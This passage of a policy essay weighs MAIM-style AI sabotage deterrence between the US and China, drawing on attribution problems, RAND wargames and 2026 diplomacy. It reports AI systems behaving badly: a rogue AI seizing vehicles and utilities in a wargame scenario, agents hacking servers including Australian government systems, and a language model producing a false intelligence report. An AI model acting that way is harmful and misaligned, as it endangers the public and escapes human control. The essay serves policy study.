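These are one analyst's judgements, and he presents them as such. They also assume that sabotage has taken place. At its best, MAIM would work without anyone having to carry out the threat, and Delaney's figure doesn't measure the chance of that.

### Threats that depend on secrets

The lower steps of the ladder are mostly computer attacks, which are hard to use as threats because they stop working once the target has seen them. A hidden way into a data centre can also disappear with the next software update, so an attacker who has one has a reason to use it early. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) counts computer attacks as likely first-strike weapons and lists the difficulty of signalling intent among the features of conflict in cyberspace. If the claim that the first Hacker-AI could shut out all later ones were true, attackers would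 have a much stronger reason to strike early.

Deterrence has a mixed record against human hackers. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), states and criminals carry out minor attacks constantly, which suggests that attempts to deter them have largely failed. Governments agree that some cyberattacks would amount to armed attacks, but not on how to tell which ones. They also hesitate to punish spying harshly because they do it themselves. Attacks severe enough to count as acts of war remain rare, though this may be partly because they are hard to carry out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, and thinks AI could change some of the reasons for this.

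States have put up with a great deal of hacking, which suggests that covert sabotage of an AI project might well not start a war. For the same reason, it might not deter anyone, since a government used to intrusions could treat another one as a nuisance, restore its backups and carry on.

An operation to defend a network can look like preparation for an attack. The Stimson Center notes that the skills and methods used for the two are often indistinguishable. If American officials found Chinese software inside a leading AI company, they would have trouble telling whether it was there to watch, to steal the model or to wreck it. That uncertainty matters more when both countries have announced that they may wreck each other's models.

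Attribution is another problem. Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's models took about a week, even with both companies trying to help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI agent used a different model's progress from an earlier break-in. In such a case, investigators could find two intruders' traces mixed together.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a project that someone is likely to sabotage is a bad investment whoever the saboteur is. That argument works when sabotage only has to obstruct a project, but it fails for the early attacks that the escalation ladder relies on to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The victim of an anonymous attack may not know who is objecting, what they object to, or even that the failure was an attack. It might also retaliate against the wrong country.

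### What players needed to know first

RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise put people in roughly this position. In the exercise's scenario, an attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, while other countries report similar attacks (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

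In all four runs, players wanted to know who was responsible before anything else, and in particular whether China was involved. Their preferred responses were incompatible:

| If the attacker was | Players wanted to |
|---|---|
| China | treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall a move against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | work quickly with China to lock down networks |

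Misidentifying the attacker could therefore be disastrous. If officials blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they would prepare to fight the country whose help they most needed, while the AI continued to spread.

Players looked for measures that would be right in every case. They settled on strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. They also worried that more attacks were coming and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

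When players learned a game week later that AI agents were responsible, those in every run wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand the AI's goals and wished the government had already set up a private channel to China for such an emergency.

Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the exercise's four runs, which were held in two-hour sessions. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled most of the rest. The players had an easier task than officials would have in a real crisis, because officials would not receive a reliable answer after a week about who was responsible.

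A second RAND exercise dealt with a race between the United States and China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, which include checking the intelligence. Belief in a lasting advantage makes MAIM's threats credible, but it may also lead states to skip these checks and make mistakes.

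### Surviving the race instead of stopping it

Some RAND researchers would rather make each country hard to hurt than threaten its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. A rival has less reason to attack if the attack would achieve little. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and leave leaders with choices however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

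In Mazarr's more detailed version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, keep up with the leaders, and protect its infrastructure and data centres by dispersing, concealing and hardening them. In a July 2026 RAND paper, Jackson adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and attacks that follow.

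MAIM's supporters would see much of this as provocative, because a state could safely make a bid for dominance from a data centre that nobody can sabotage, and hiding the data centre would give rivals another reason to fear such a bid. Both camps appeal to the Cold War, but Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that the superpowers left themselves open to attack, while Mazarr stresses that each protected its ability to strike back, so neither could gain by striking first. The superpowers could do both by protecting their missile submarines and leaving their cities exposed. With AI, states can't so easily separate what they protect from what they leave exposed, since the same data centre may run hospitals' software one month and train a superintelligence the next.

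Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with AI excelling in some fields long before others, and years between a discovery and a usable weapon. No single advance would then give one country absolute power, and a resilient rival would have time to adapt. If recursive AI development instead took a few months and produced weapons that nobody could resist, stronger defences might not save the country that came second. MAIM would at least target the period when intervention mattered most, although countries would also have the least warning then.

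Resilience measures such as backups, manual controls and well-defended networks help against an attack by a rogue AI, a foreign state or a criminal, even before anyone knows which is responsible. They are similar to the measures that players in RAND's game chose when they didn't know whom to blame. But they don't stop a reckless developer from building a rogue AI.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

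China and the United States took a small step towards better communication when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that, by the American account, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its account that AI must stay under human control.

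Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent accidents, rather than as arms control. The agreement sets no limits on AI development and has no inspections or penalties. It therefore provides some of the communication that MAIM requires, but not the verification. It could serve a strategy of resilience equally well, so it doesn't show that either government has accepted the reasoning behind MAIM. MAIM depends on officials fearing that decisive defeat is approaching, and early in 2026 Mazarr judged that officials in neither country saw it that way.

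Before the visit, two experts had recommended more in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson, an American, wanted only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed similar red lines and a military hotline for AI incidents. He warned that one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side might mistake the response for an attack. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas by mid-September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

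A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials won't talk until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days, while leaders in the experts' scenarios had only minutes.

An incident in spring 2026 shows what such a channel would have to handle. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Sailors can board a ship and inspect its cargo, but there is no such simple way to settle a doubt about a rival's AI project, so the same kind of mistake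 could last longer.

*US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that news broke during Xi's visit that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If Chinese officials found an American company's AI in their government's servers, they might well suspect one, and under MAIM they would already be expecting sabotage.

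Threat Beat's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a shift in American cyber policy towards using autonomous agents for disruption as well as defence. That could make the ladder's lower steps easier to take. It also makes an accidental attack harder to distinguish from an ordered one, since officials could no longer assume that a person had chosen the target.

### Signs of a calmer or more dangerous rivalry

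No state has yet openly made a MAIM threat, so the best evidence for now would come from exercises. Researchers could run the same crisis many times, changing one thing at a time: whether the rivals have threatened sabotage, how clear their red lines are, how much each can see, and how long attribution takes. They would count how often teams slowed their AI projects, hid them or attacked. If threatened teams slowed down more often than teams that weren't threatened, and attacked no more often, that would support MAIM. If they mostly hid their projects and attacked earlier, that would support the critics.

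RAND's exercise had only four runs, partly because people are expensive to assemble. AI players could take part in hundreds of runs. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise for members of Congress, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played China's government. Such an agent's behaviour might reflect its training documents more than the country's leaders, so researchers would need to compare it with human experts on China.

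Governments' behaviour would be more convincing evidence. Signs that threats were steadying the rivalry would include states admitting inspectors, giving notice of their largest training runs, and promptly using the incident channel when an AI caused trouble abroad. Signs that threats were inflaming it would include developers moving underground or no longer publishing what their models could do, states answering each act of sabotage they discovered with a larger one, or leaders authorising commanders to strike data centres without consulting them. A slowdown in AI development would prove little by itself, because a shortage of chips or money could also cause it. It would be stronger evidence if projects slowed soon after a specific threat and sped up again when the threat became less believable.
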